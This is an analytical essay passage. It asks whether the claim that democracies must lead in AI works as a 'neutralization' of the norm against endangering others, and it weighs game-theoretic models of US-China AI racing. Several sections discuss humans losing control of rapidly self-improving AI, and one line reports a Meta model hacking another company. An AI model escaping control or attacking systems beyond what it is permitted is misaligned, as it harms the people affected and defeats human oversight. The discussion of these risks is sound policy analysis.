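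This version also makes it hard to trust any single country. Amodei told CBS in September that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company, and that he would prefer some kind of joint oversight by elected governments. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the exchange and objects that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all.

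The coalition proposed in Amodei's June essay comes closest to representing everyone. It would start with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries willing to meet its standards in return for chips, shared economic benefits and mutual defense. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs, but would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties at home. Ideally, Amodei writes, the whole world would join. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports a coalition on more practical grounds, arguing that not even the United States can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

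Countries can join an open coalition by changing their conduct, so there is less reason to suspect that "democracies" is just a polite word for the speaker's own side. But the coalition still deliberately disadvantages countries outside it, and its founding members write the entry rules.

Amodei also counts the Chinese people among those he wants to protect. He wrote in January that they are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI-enabled repression. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it strange to concede this while helping the American government develop weapons. The concession makes sense if the purpose of the lead is to protect people from repressive governments wherever they live, but it makes less sense if the purpose is to benefit Americans.

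### The limits that its holders accept

Amodei's central rule is that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Of the four tools on his list, he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a democracy's own citizens altogether. He accepts autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, with great care, because democracies may need them for defense. His main fear about these two is that a few people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

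In June he turned the rule into proposals for American law. The government would have to:

- make autonomous weapons answer to courts and legislatures, possibly through an off switch held by judges or a legal review panel;
- ban fully autonomous weapons at home, including in law enforcement;
- stop buying Americans' data from private companies for bulk analysis;
- give anyone facing government action against them AI at least as capable as the government's own.

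He also wants checks on AI companies. thezvi reports that in January he ranked the CCP first among the actors he feared, democracies that are competitive in AI second, and AI companies fourth.

The rule protects citizens of democracies much better than it protects people abroad. According to The Decoder, Amodei thinks democracies may use the same tools against autocracies, and wants their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He can defend the difference by arguing that a government could rob its own citizens of the power to vote it out. But people targeted by foreign propaganda have no vote over it. The Decoder also doubts that the rule is enough at home, since Palantir, through which Anthropic supplies its models for classified work, also sells software that the immigration authorities use to track migrants.

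The case also includes limits on the danger that developers may create. Amodei proposes that the government regulate the most powerful models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test them for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Altman prefers that the state pay for safety testing without making companies wait for its approval. In September Amodei went further and called for the industry to pace its progress.

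Someone who accepts these limits is not claiming that loyalty to democracy justifies every action. But neither the May paper nor the June essay specifies a level of risk at which democracies should give up the lead. Amodei writes that the rules may have to become much stricter if AI comes to resemble weaponizable nuclear material. He does not say what should happen if the stricter rules would let China catch up.

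## Reasons to read the claim as a neutralization

Accepted exceptions to a norm usually have an end point. Permission to kill in war, for example, ends when the enemy surrenders. The May paper and the June essay give no end point for the democratic lead, and an exception without one can justify almost any risk. This is one reason to suspect that the democratic-lead claim works the way Sykes and Matza described, by letting people who fear a technology build it without thinking badly of themselves.

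### What officials and companies have said

The norm at stake prohibits endangering others without their consent. The appeal has four marks. The person making it affirms that norm, puts another above it, acts for a smaller group and disclaims private gain.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, comes closest to this pattern. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote his view that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend. Hegseth acknowledges the danger but accepts it for the sake of American military strength. A careful official might also compare the two risks this way, so whether his claim is a neutralization depends largely on whether anyone at the Pentagon tried to estimate them.

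Other American officials fit the pattern less well. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), President Biden warned in his farewell address that AI could create new threats without safeguards, and also insisted that America and not China must lead. He affirmed both norms and asked for both. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan by declaring a race for "global dominance", a line that mentions no danger for the race to override. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, writing that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. If safety means American leadership, the two cannot conflict, and nobody needs to appeal to a higher loyalty to justify putting one above the other.

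Anthropic is the hardest case to classify. Its chief executive affirms the norm more plainly than almost anyone, warning of casualties in the millions. But in the May paper, Anthropic uses the phrase "risks to humanity" for authoritarian systems with access to frontier AI. It grants that the technology carries other risks that call for talks with China. It never says that loyalty to democracies outweighs safety, and argues instead that a lead would make safety easier. If that is true, Anthropic has no dilemma and is not making the appeal. If it is false, the claim about China makes the danger seem acceptable, and Anthropic is making the appeal after all. On private gain, Anthropic openly complains that Chinese labs free-ride on billions of dollars of American investment when they distill American models, and it treats the companies' loss as a loss to national security.

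OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan concern a different norm, copyright. Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in them, with at least one in every policy proposal, including the request to relax copyright limits on training data. An essay in The Wire China by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke quotes OpenAI's warning that without this change "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". This is certainly an appeal to loyalty, but copyright protects authors and publishers, and setting it aside does not cause a catastrophe. Elsewhere, Altman does affirm the more serious norm against risking catastrophe when he counts loss of human control among the major risks. He also told a Senate hearing in 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

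Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued against concentrating power over AI in his essay "The Future is for Everyone," published in August 2026, days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* quotes his view that it is "inherently problematic" to think AI so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. He concedes that models need safety criteria, and he promised Meta's independent directors the power to approve them. But someone who believes that spreading AI widely is safer does not think he is breaking the norm, so he has little to neutralize.

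Zuckerberg still appeals to loyalty to America. He wrote that the United States "will not be able to lead" if it restricts distillation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He also wants the government to review models flexibly, without a fixed timetable. Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) points out that flexible rules for open models would help Meta against OpenAI and Anthropic.

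The theory fits the people who worry most about AI better than it fits those who hardly worry. When Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", his headline expressed no misgiving that needed neutralizing. The theory is therefore awkward to use as an accusation, because it fits the more conscientious speakers best, and having a norm to neutralize does not make them worse than people who never saw the problem.

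### One loyalty, opposite policies

Companies that agree America must lead often disagree about what this requires. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Anthropic objects mainly to fraudulent accounts, so the two positions are not exact opposites, but each company says American leadership depends on its own view. Anthropic sells access to models that rivals want to copy, while Meta is trying to catch up and gives some of its models away.

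People also defend opposite chip policies as ways to win the AI race. Anthropic wants tighter export controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Transformer reports that the Biden administration restricted chip sales to win the race, and that officials in the Trump administration argued for selling more chips for the same reason.

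People who share a goal can honestly disagree about the means, but loyalty to the nation cannot fully explain the companies' positions when each company's idea of what the nation needs matches what its own business needs. The executives may still believe what they say, just as the gang member who takes his share of the robbery may believe he acted out of loyalty.

### Who tells the story of a race with China

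The best-known attack on the race story is Ó hÉigeartaigh's "The most dangerous fiction". He notes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, then compares what Americans say about China with how people in China describe their own aims. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he concludes that the stronger versions of the story are "nearly exclusively promoted in the West". He adds that many of its prominent promoters stand to benefit through their investments or looser regulation.

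His evidence about China mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks. In The Wire China, he and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and that its leaders have not made it a national priority. They see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They argue that the race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify racing. Transformer also reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power.

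If this is right, it weakens Aschenbrenner's version of the democratic-lead claim, in which China recognizes the importance of AGI and competes for it, more than Anthropic's. Anthropic's version depends only on the weaker assumption that China will keep building powerful AI and wants to lead in it. Transformer also reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and that China's latest Five-Year Plan cautiously mentions exploring paths to it.

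Transformer's own investigation draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Lu, Snell and Hashim. The four trace how the technology industry has used the story since 2017, through testimony, advertisements, policy submissions, government contracts and the careers of officials. They find that people have invoked China in support of several quite different ends:

- Avoiding regulation. Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
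- Military work. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defense contracts in the same period.
- Public money. In 2017 Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".
- Investment returns. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

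Other researchers have reached similar conclusions using different methods. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses warned against copying China's approach to regulation and tied unfettered development to American values, and that some senators then made the same connection. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found that companies had used the arms-race argument against a federal data protection law, antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words about AI from politicians, officials, companies, academics and the public in the EU, the UK and the US. He found that race and war were among the four dominant frames, and that industry speakers chose their frames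 deliberately while advocates for safer AI did not.

These studies are good evidence about who benefits from the story and who repeats it, but weaker evidence about who convinced governments of it. The order of speakers in a hearing does not establish influence, especially when a national commission, itself full of industry insiders, had already warned Congress about China's AI plans in 2021. But Transformer also names defense officials, think tanks and a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk among those who shaped American policy. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder, which Transformer discloses. Profit does not obviously explain the foundation's part in the story, and Transformer grants that some advocates are "true believers".

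People who benefit from a claim can still be right. A firm that sells flood defenses will talk about floods more than other people do, but the risk of flooding may be real. The research gives outsiders a reason to check the claim about China rather than take the companies' word for it.

Timing mattered to Sykes and Matza because a justification that comes before an act helps to make it possible. Several critics think the race story can do something similar among nations, which would mean that the people who plead a dilemma helped to create it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story takes hold. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports warnings in a Cambridge essay collection that the framing could fulfil itself and narrow political choices.

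### How the story pictures China

Most critics of the arms-race story worry that it unsettles international relations or makes AI less safe. Kerry McInerney argues that it also revives old racial ideas, such as the "yellow peril" of a menacing East Asia, and the political scientist Samuel Huntington's picture of world politics as a clash of civilizations. This matters for the theory because a loyalty feels higher when the people outside it seem alien. A speaker who sees China as a single hostile civilization can easily forget that a reckless race also endangers 1.4 billion Chinese people. This brings the appeal to loyalty close to what Sykes and Matza called denial of the victim. McInerney's criticism does not fit every proponent. Anthropic says that it is concerned about the Chinese Communist Party and does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. Racial themes in a policy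 document are also weak evidence of what its writers privately feel.

### Earlier cases of loyalty to the nation

In July 1987 the Marine officer Oliver North told Congress why he had deceived it. While on the staff of the National Security Council, he had helped run a secret program that sold arms to Iran and supported the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels to whom Congress had cut off military aid. North said lying did not come easily to him, but he had to weigh "the difference between lives and lies". He affirmed the norm against lying, described a dilemma and said he had acted for his country. A jury later convicted him on three counts, including accepting a home security system as an illegal gift. An appeals court set the convictions aside because of the immunity he had received for his testimony.

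Alvarez, who studied a far worse crime, the Holocaust, argued that the techniques of neutralization helped people who had grown up with the prohibition on murder to take part in it. Nazi leaders presented the killing as a duty to the German people. In a speech to SS generals in October 1943, Heinrich Himmler lied that the Jews wanted to destroy the Germans, and said that the Germans had a moral right to destroy them. He also said that nobody had the right to take so much as a cigarette from the victims for himself.

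North's case shows that a person can say publicly and with feeling that he acted for the nation and still have taken something for himself. Himmler's speech shows that even a sincere refusal of private gain proves nothing about whether an act is right, and that an appeal to the nation often depends on a claim about what the enemy will do. AI developers are not in the same moral position as either man. Unlike the Nazis, who meant to kill their victims, developers want to avoid the catastrophe they risk, and they would suffer it with everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI make their argument openly, whereas North hid his program from the legislature. They can also point to real repression by the Chinese government in Xinjiang.

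### Replies to this reading

Proponents can answer that they act for humanity, not a small group. This is a good answer if they count everyone's interests equally when they estimate the risks. A developer might ask how much extra danger a faster pace creates for people in Brazil or Indonesia, who would bear part of that danger without a vote on it. Someone who asks only what happens to America if China wins is speaking for America, even if he mentions humanity.

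Another answer is that the state approves, since American leaders of both parties accept the argument for a lead. Republican Senator Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". The research on hearings and lobbying weakens this answer somewhat, because a government that has adopted an industry's argument is a poor independent check on it. But elected officials hear from interested parties on every subject and are still responsible for what they accept. The more serious weakness is that the approval comes only from countries that expect to lead.

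The strongest objection to the theory is that many proponents believe they are right. Sykes and Matza exempted conscientious objectors and others who act from full conviction, because such people have no guilt to relieve. Andreessen probably belongs in this group, since he thinks Chinese dominance is the greatest risk AI poses. Amodei is harder to classify because he describes AI as possibly catastrophic and would like everyone to go more slowly, but he continues to build it. This looks like the discomfort of someone who is neutralizing, but it would look the same in someone who had judged correctly, since a person who chooses rightly between two serious duties can still regret failing to meet the other.

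### Telling a sincere judgment from a neutralization

Since regret does not separate the two, one has to look at how people handle the justification. Several observations would help:

1. They name a stopping point. Someone who has really weighed two norms can say what would tip the balance, such as a failed safety test, an estimated level of risk or a lead long enough to slow down. Someone who wants permission has no use for a stopping point.
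2. They check whether the race is real. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes between people racing and people having good reason to race, and notes that only the latter could justify the danger. If someone said he had to risk your family's lives to win a chess championship, you would want to know whether he was actually in one. A sincere proponent should therefore welcome evidence that China is not racing, and should look for it.
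3. Their conduct changes when the facts do. Suppose China fell far behind, or offered an agreement that inspectors could verify. A sincere proponent would then slow down or negotiate. If he kept the same pace and found a new reason for it, the old reason was probably not what moved him.
4. They ask for no more than the loyalty requires. A threat from China might justify secrecy about a weapon or priority in building power plants. It is a much weaker reason for relaxing copyright, and a proponent who attaches it to every request on his list invites doubt about all of them.
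5. They accept the same plea from the other side. A Chinese engineer could say that his country must not fall under American domination. Someone who appeals only to his nation has to grant that this is as good as his own reason. Someone who appeals to democracy can refuse, but he then has to hold his own government to democratic standards too.
6. They accept costs for it. The best evidence of loyalty is a choice that helps the group and hurts the person who makes it, such as supporting a rule that costs his company revenue. This is hard to fake, though a company may also accept a small cost because the reputation is worth more.
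7. They answer their critics. After Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI's dangers with two Chinese scientists, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. That remark condemns the condemners without answering them.

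## Does racing make democracies safer?

Some critics of the AI race argue that racing would make a democratic country less safe. If they are right, the appeal to loyalty fails even for people who think loyalty to that country could justify the danger, just as a theft committed for a gang does not help the gang if it leads the police to all its members.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give the most systematic version of this argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They grant that nations should do whatever serves their own interests, but conclude that racing serves no nation's interests, including those of the likely winner.

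### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

In their account, a racing country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and also tries to slow its rivals. They trace the case for doing so to four assumptions:

1. Somebody could build AGI, or something about as powerful, fairly soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
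4. Some other country is racing already, or probably will.

A country that believes all four seems to face a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither betrayed the other than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign payoffs to the four possible outcomes and revise them three times as their argument proceeds. The table shows the payoffs to one side, and the other side faces the same payoffs.

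| Outcome | Proponents' view | Mutual race is more dangerous | Winning is worth less | Cooperation is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is the dominant strategy: it gives a better result whatever the rival does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to trust only the order of the numbers, not their size.

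### What the added danger changes

The second column lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Proponents often say that technical research will make AI do what its builders intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this would remove only one of at least five catastrophic risks. Whoever controls an obedient AGI could still misuse it, and a frightened rival could still start a preventive war. Rapid shocks could add up until institutions collapse, or people could gradually hand over power to AI systems. Laws, treaties and public debate are the main defenses against these dangers, and they take time that a race does not allow.

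Racing also makes technical safety research harder. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Much of this research consists of tests meant to show when a system has become too dangerous to develop further, and these tests are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

None of this changes what each side should do. Racing still beats holding back, by 4 to 3 if the rival holds back and by 1 to 0 if the rival races. A country can believe that a race would be terrible and still have reason to join, because being the only one to stay out looks worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that judging extinction much worse than domination by a rival could change this result, but they set that comparison aside because it needs its own argument.

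In the third column, the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. A one-generation lead might not be enough. A country might need something like level 30 AI while its rival is still at level 15, and a lead that large is hard to keep. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies probably reach level two or three, and only the fifth would stop a determined attack by a major state. A rival could therefore steal the leading model or sabotage the data center that runs it. AI that rapidly improved itself might produce a big enough lead, but it would also be harder to control, and if humans lost control of it, no country would have the advantage.

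Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum slightly overstate their result when they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at this point. By their own numbers, racing now does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a cautious government loses nothing by racing.

Only the fourth column changes a country's best choice. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that countries that cooperate could also share safety research, prevent misuse and lower the risk of war. A country now does best to hold back if its rival does, though racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both sides want the same outcome, but each will choose it only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

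The argument therefore relies more on the benefits of cooperation than on the dangers of racing. This is a weak point, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that assessing how likely the necessary cooperation is goes beyond the scope of their paper. They answer mainly that Cold War rivals managed to cooperate, and that countries would want to cooperate if they understood the risks.

### Provoking the rival

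They also argue that each side's choice influences the other's, an effect that their payoff tables leave out. When one country races, its rival has more reason to fear domination and may conclude that mutual restraint is hopeless.

A calculation shows how much this matters, though it takes the numbers more literally than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise. Suppose that American racing would make China certain to race, while American restraint would leave a one-in-four chance that China races anyway. On the proponents' own payoffs, racing gives the United States 2, and restraint gives it an expected 2.25 (three-quarters of 3). Restraint is therefore better even in the original prisoner's dilemma, as long as the chance that China races anyway is below one in three. With the payoffs in the last column, that threshold rises to 80%.

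How much American conduct influences China is therefore one of the main points in dispute. If China would race regardless, the provocation argument fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race, because they think no country is ever certain to race. Amodei's premise that authoritarian states would keep building AI if democracies stopped is weaker than the claim that they would certainly race, since a country can build AI without racing.

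### The trap in winning

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the assumptions used to justify racing count against it. The title refers to a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The case for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task, assumes that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

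If both assumptions are true, a nuclear-armed rival that saw an American project nearing success would expect to lose its independence. It would have reason to attack the project first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centers. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this, and find a problem with each:

- China might not realize what superintelligence means. In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
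- The United States might keep its progress secret. This is unlikely with a project that needs so many chips and so much power, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might think it could win. This requires a close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

The last of these is a problem for the premise that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. A lead big enough to do that is also big enough to alarm the country that is behind, at least if both sides expect the winner to dominate the world. China has some reason to expect this. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), called for democracies to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

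They make a similar argument about control. To overpower every other military and AI system, a superintelligence would probably have to improve very quickly. Control methods that worked on earlier systems might then fail, with little time to find new ones. Katzke and Futerman take no view on how likely loss of control is, and claim only that it is both more likely and more harmful if the assumptions behind racing are true.

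A country that avoided war and kept control of its AI could still lose its democracy. The few people in charge of the winning system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Amodei shares this fear and proposes off switches and legal review to address it. Katzke and Futerman think such safeguards may not be feasible in a race, which rewards speed and secrecy.

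They also model the choice as a trust dilemma, with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the rival races. But they admit that a rational government might still race when doing so endangers humanity. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling the superintelligence it is about to build. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops, and it counts Chinese dominance as just as bad as loss of control. It therefore races, accepting a 10% risk of losing control to avoid a 20% risk of Chinese dominance. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would make stopping the better choice.

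In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, Matthew Rendall joined Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum to make the case to scholars of international relations. They describe three risks: a rival could overtake the country that started the race, the race could lead to war, and humans could lose control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new because it threatens the winner too.

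They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and neither China nor the United States would lightly strike a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could wrongly expect to win a war. Even an unfounded fear of a surprise attack could make governments quick to attack. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be especially dangerous.

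Rendall and his co-authors also examine Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea that America could give up part of its lead to make AI safe. They think it depends on several doubtful assumptions. China would have to let America reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept an American safety regime or fall without unacceptable harm. Washington would also have to care about safety once it was ahead, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. That last objection concerns one government, which voters can replace, but the plan does depend on who governs while America is ahead.

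Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, used the point about control to criticize Amodei's 2024 proposal for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would stay ahead in AI. In his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argued that the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that both sides lose a race to build something nobody can control. His argument is decisive if control is very unlikely. If control is likely but uncertain, the entente strategy is a gamble, and one has to compare the odds.

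### How dreading a rival makes both sides careless

People who say that democracies must lead usually add that an authoritarian victory would be terrible. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this belief can itself make a race more dangerous. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

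A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. With n teams, the model settles where no team can gain by changing its own choice, at

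s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and μ = 0.5, the results are:

| Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% |

To see why, suppose both teams start at full safety, and one considers cutting its safety by 0.01. This raises its chance of winning by 0.01 divided by μ, which is 2 percentage points. The team values its own victory e more than its rival's, so the cut raises its expected payoff by 0.02 × e. The cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005.

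With an enmity of 0.25, the gain equals the loss of 0.005, so the team has no reason to cut safety. With an enmity of 1, the gain is 0.02, four times the loss, so the team cuts its safety. The other team does the same, and both continue until safety reaches 0.25. At that level most victories would end in disaster, so winning is worth too little to justify further cuts.

This process leaves both teams worse off than if they had agreed to stay at full safety, even when each considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe (an enmity of 1). In that case, each team's expected payoff is 0.125 instead of 0.5.

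The appeal to loyalty can raise enmity directly. A speaker who convinces his country that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster moves that country down the table, and the rival may move down too when it hears what he said. He may be right about the rival, since high enmity might be an accurate judgment of a brutal government. But spreading that judgment is dangerous even when it is accurate, and exaggerating it adds to the danger for no reason.

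Armstrong and colleagues also give proponents some support, because in their model a larger lead makes the winner safer if all the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.25 gives full safety when enmity is 0.25, but safety of only 0.25 when enmity is 1. The enmity that matters is that of the team behind, because the leader has to cut corners only if the other team would take risks to stop it from winning. An American lead would therefore provide less safety the more China dreaded an American victory.

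The model is very simple. It gives every team the same enmity and treats rivals as equally careful, which proponents deny about Chinese developers. It also never lets a team with the highest enmity think that a disaster would be worse than losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove this last restriction. Two states each choose between pausing, which they assume is completely safe, and racing, which they assume carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The cost of a catastrophe can be much larger than the benefit of winning. They find four kinds of outcome:

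- If the cost looks high enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other.
- If it looks low, both race, especially when they are nearly level.
- In between, both will pause if each trusts the other to, and otherwise both will race.
- Sometimes the leader pauses and the laggard races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

Opponents of a pause fear the last outcome most. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues agree that there currently seems to be little room for a stable pause, though they think that room is growing as more people take loss of control seriously. The 15% figure is their own estimate from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

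These papers are not independent. Dung is an author of three of them, and two of his co-authors on the 2026 model work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until people can do so safely. Several of the papers are preprints. Readers can check the game theory, but the payoffs are judgments, and different payoffs would lead to different advice.

### How far ahead the United States is

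The size of the American lead determines how much caution it could pay for, and estimates differ by what they measure.

| Measure | Estimated American lead | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | At least several months | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Total computing power, 2025 | About 10 times China's, or one to two years | Astral Codex Ten |
| Computing power if America tightened its restrictions | About 11 times China's | Anthropic, May 2026 |
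| Computing power added in 2026, without smuggling | 31 times China's | Institute for Progress |
| The same, with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times China's | Institute for Progress |

The 2025 figures and the projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, come from Scott Alexander's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. They predate the models of 2026, and all of them are imprecise. Still, America's lead in models seems much smaller than its lead in chips would suggest. Alexander thinks most advances in one country soon spread to the other or get stolen, and Anthropic blames smuggling and distillation. If a lead is this easy to lose, a developer cannot count on having a year or two to spend on safety.

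Alexander also doubts that a lead in models matters most. China is already better than America at advanced manufacturing, and could put a slightly worse model into its factories and drones while American companies use their better one to answer users' questions.

Alexander's main point is that safety rules would take away little of America's lead. The laws discussed in 2025 in California and New York would have made the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander estimated that the testing might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a top model. People at AI companies told him that delays and paperwork could bring the total to 1% of the training cost. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. Together, these costs would reduce America's tenfold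 advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times, which by his conversion is a loss of less than a week.

This is a good answer to people who oppose every safety rule because of China, but it does not cover stronger measures. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block a dangerous model, which could mean months of delay. If China did not pause too, the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 would use up a quarter to a half of a lead of one or two years, and perhaps all of a lead of several months.

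Chip policy affects America's lead more than any of the rules Alexander examined. The Institute for Progress calculates that selling China advanced chips would shrink America's advantage in new computing power to about twofold. The American government has since loosened its controls repeatedly. Rendall and his co-authors note that it now lets Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which they take as a sign that Washington is not consistently racing either. A politician who rejects a 1% cost because America must stay ahead, but accepts chip sales that would give up most of the lead, is not acting on the reason he gives.

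### Whether China is racing

The case for racing depends on there being a rival that is racing or soon will be. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that most influential Chinese policy advisers do not expect AGI soon, which is evidence against this. The behavior of both countries is too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between the two countries, and that anyone could download many of the leading models. A year later, Rendall and his co-authors still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

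Scott Alexander describes the Chinese strategy as "fast follow" in Astral Codex Ten. Under this strategy, China accepts that its models will lag by a year or two while it spends about a decade catching up in chip production, and meanwhile tries to win on applications. Alexander thinks this would make no sense for a government that expected superintelligence soon, because China's advantage in robots and drones would be nearly worthless if a rival built it first.

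Some evidence points the other way. Eddie Wu, one of the Chinese executives who say they want to build AGI, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence at Alibaba, backed by more than $53 billion in investment. A company's ambitions don't establish what its government plans, but American companies had similar ambitions before Washington began describing AI development as a race. A government might also hide a crash program, though a large one would be hard to hide for long.

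On the best reading of this evidence, China is not visibly sprinting toward superintelligence, which weakens the case for an American sprint more than the case for a lead. The evidence could go out of date quickly, since both countries can change course within months.

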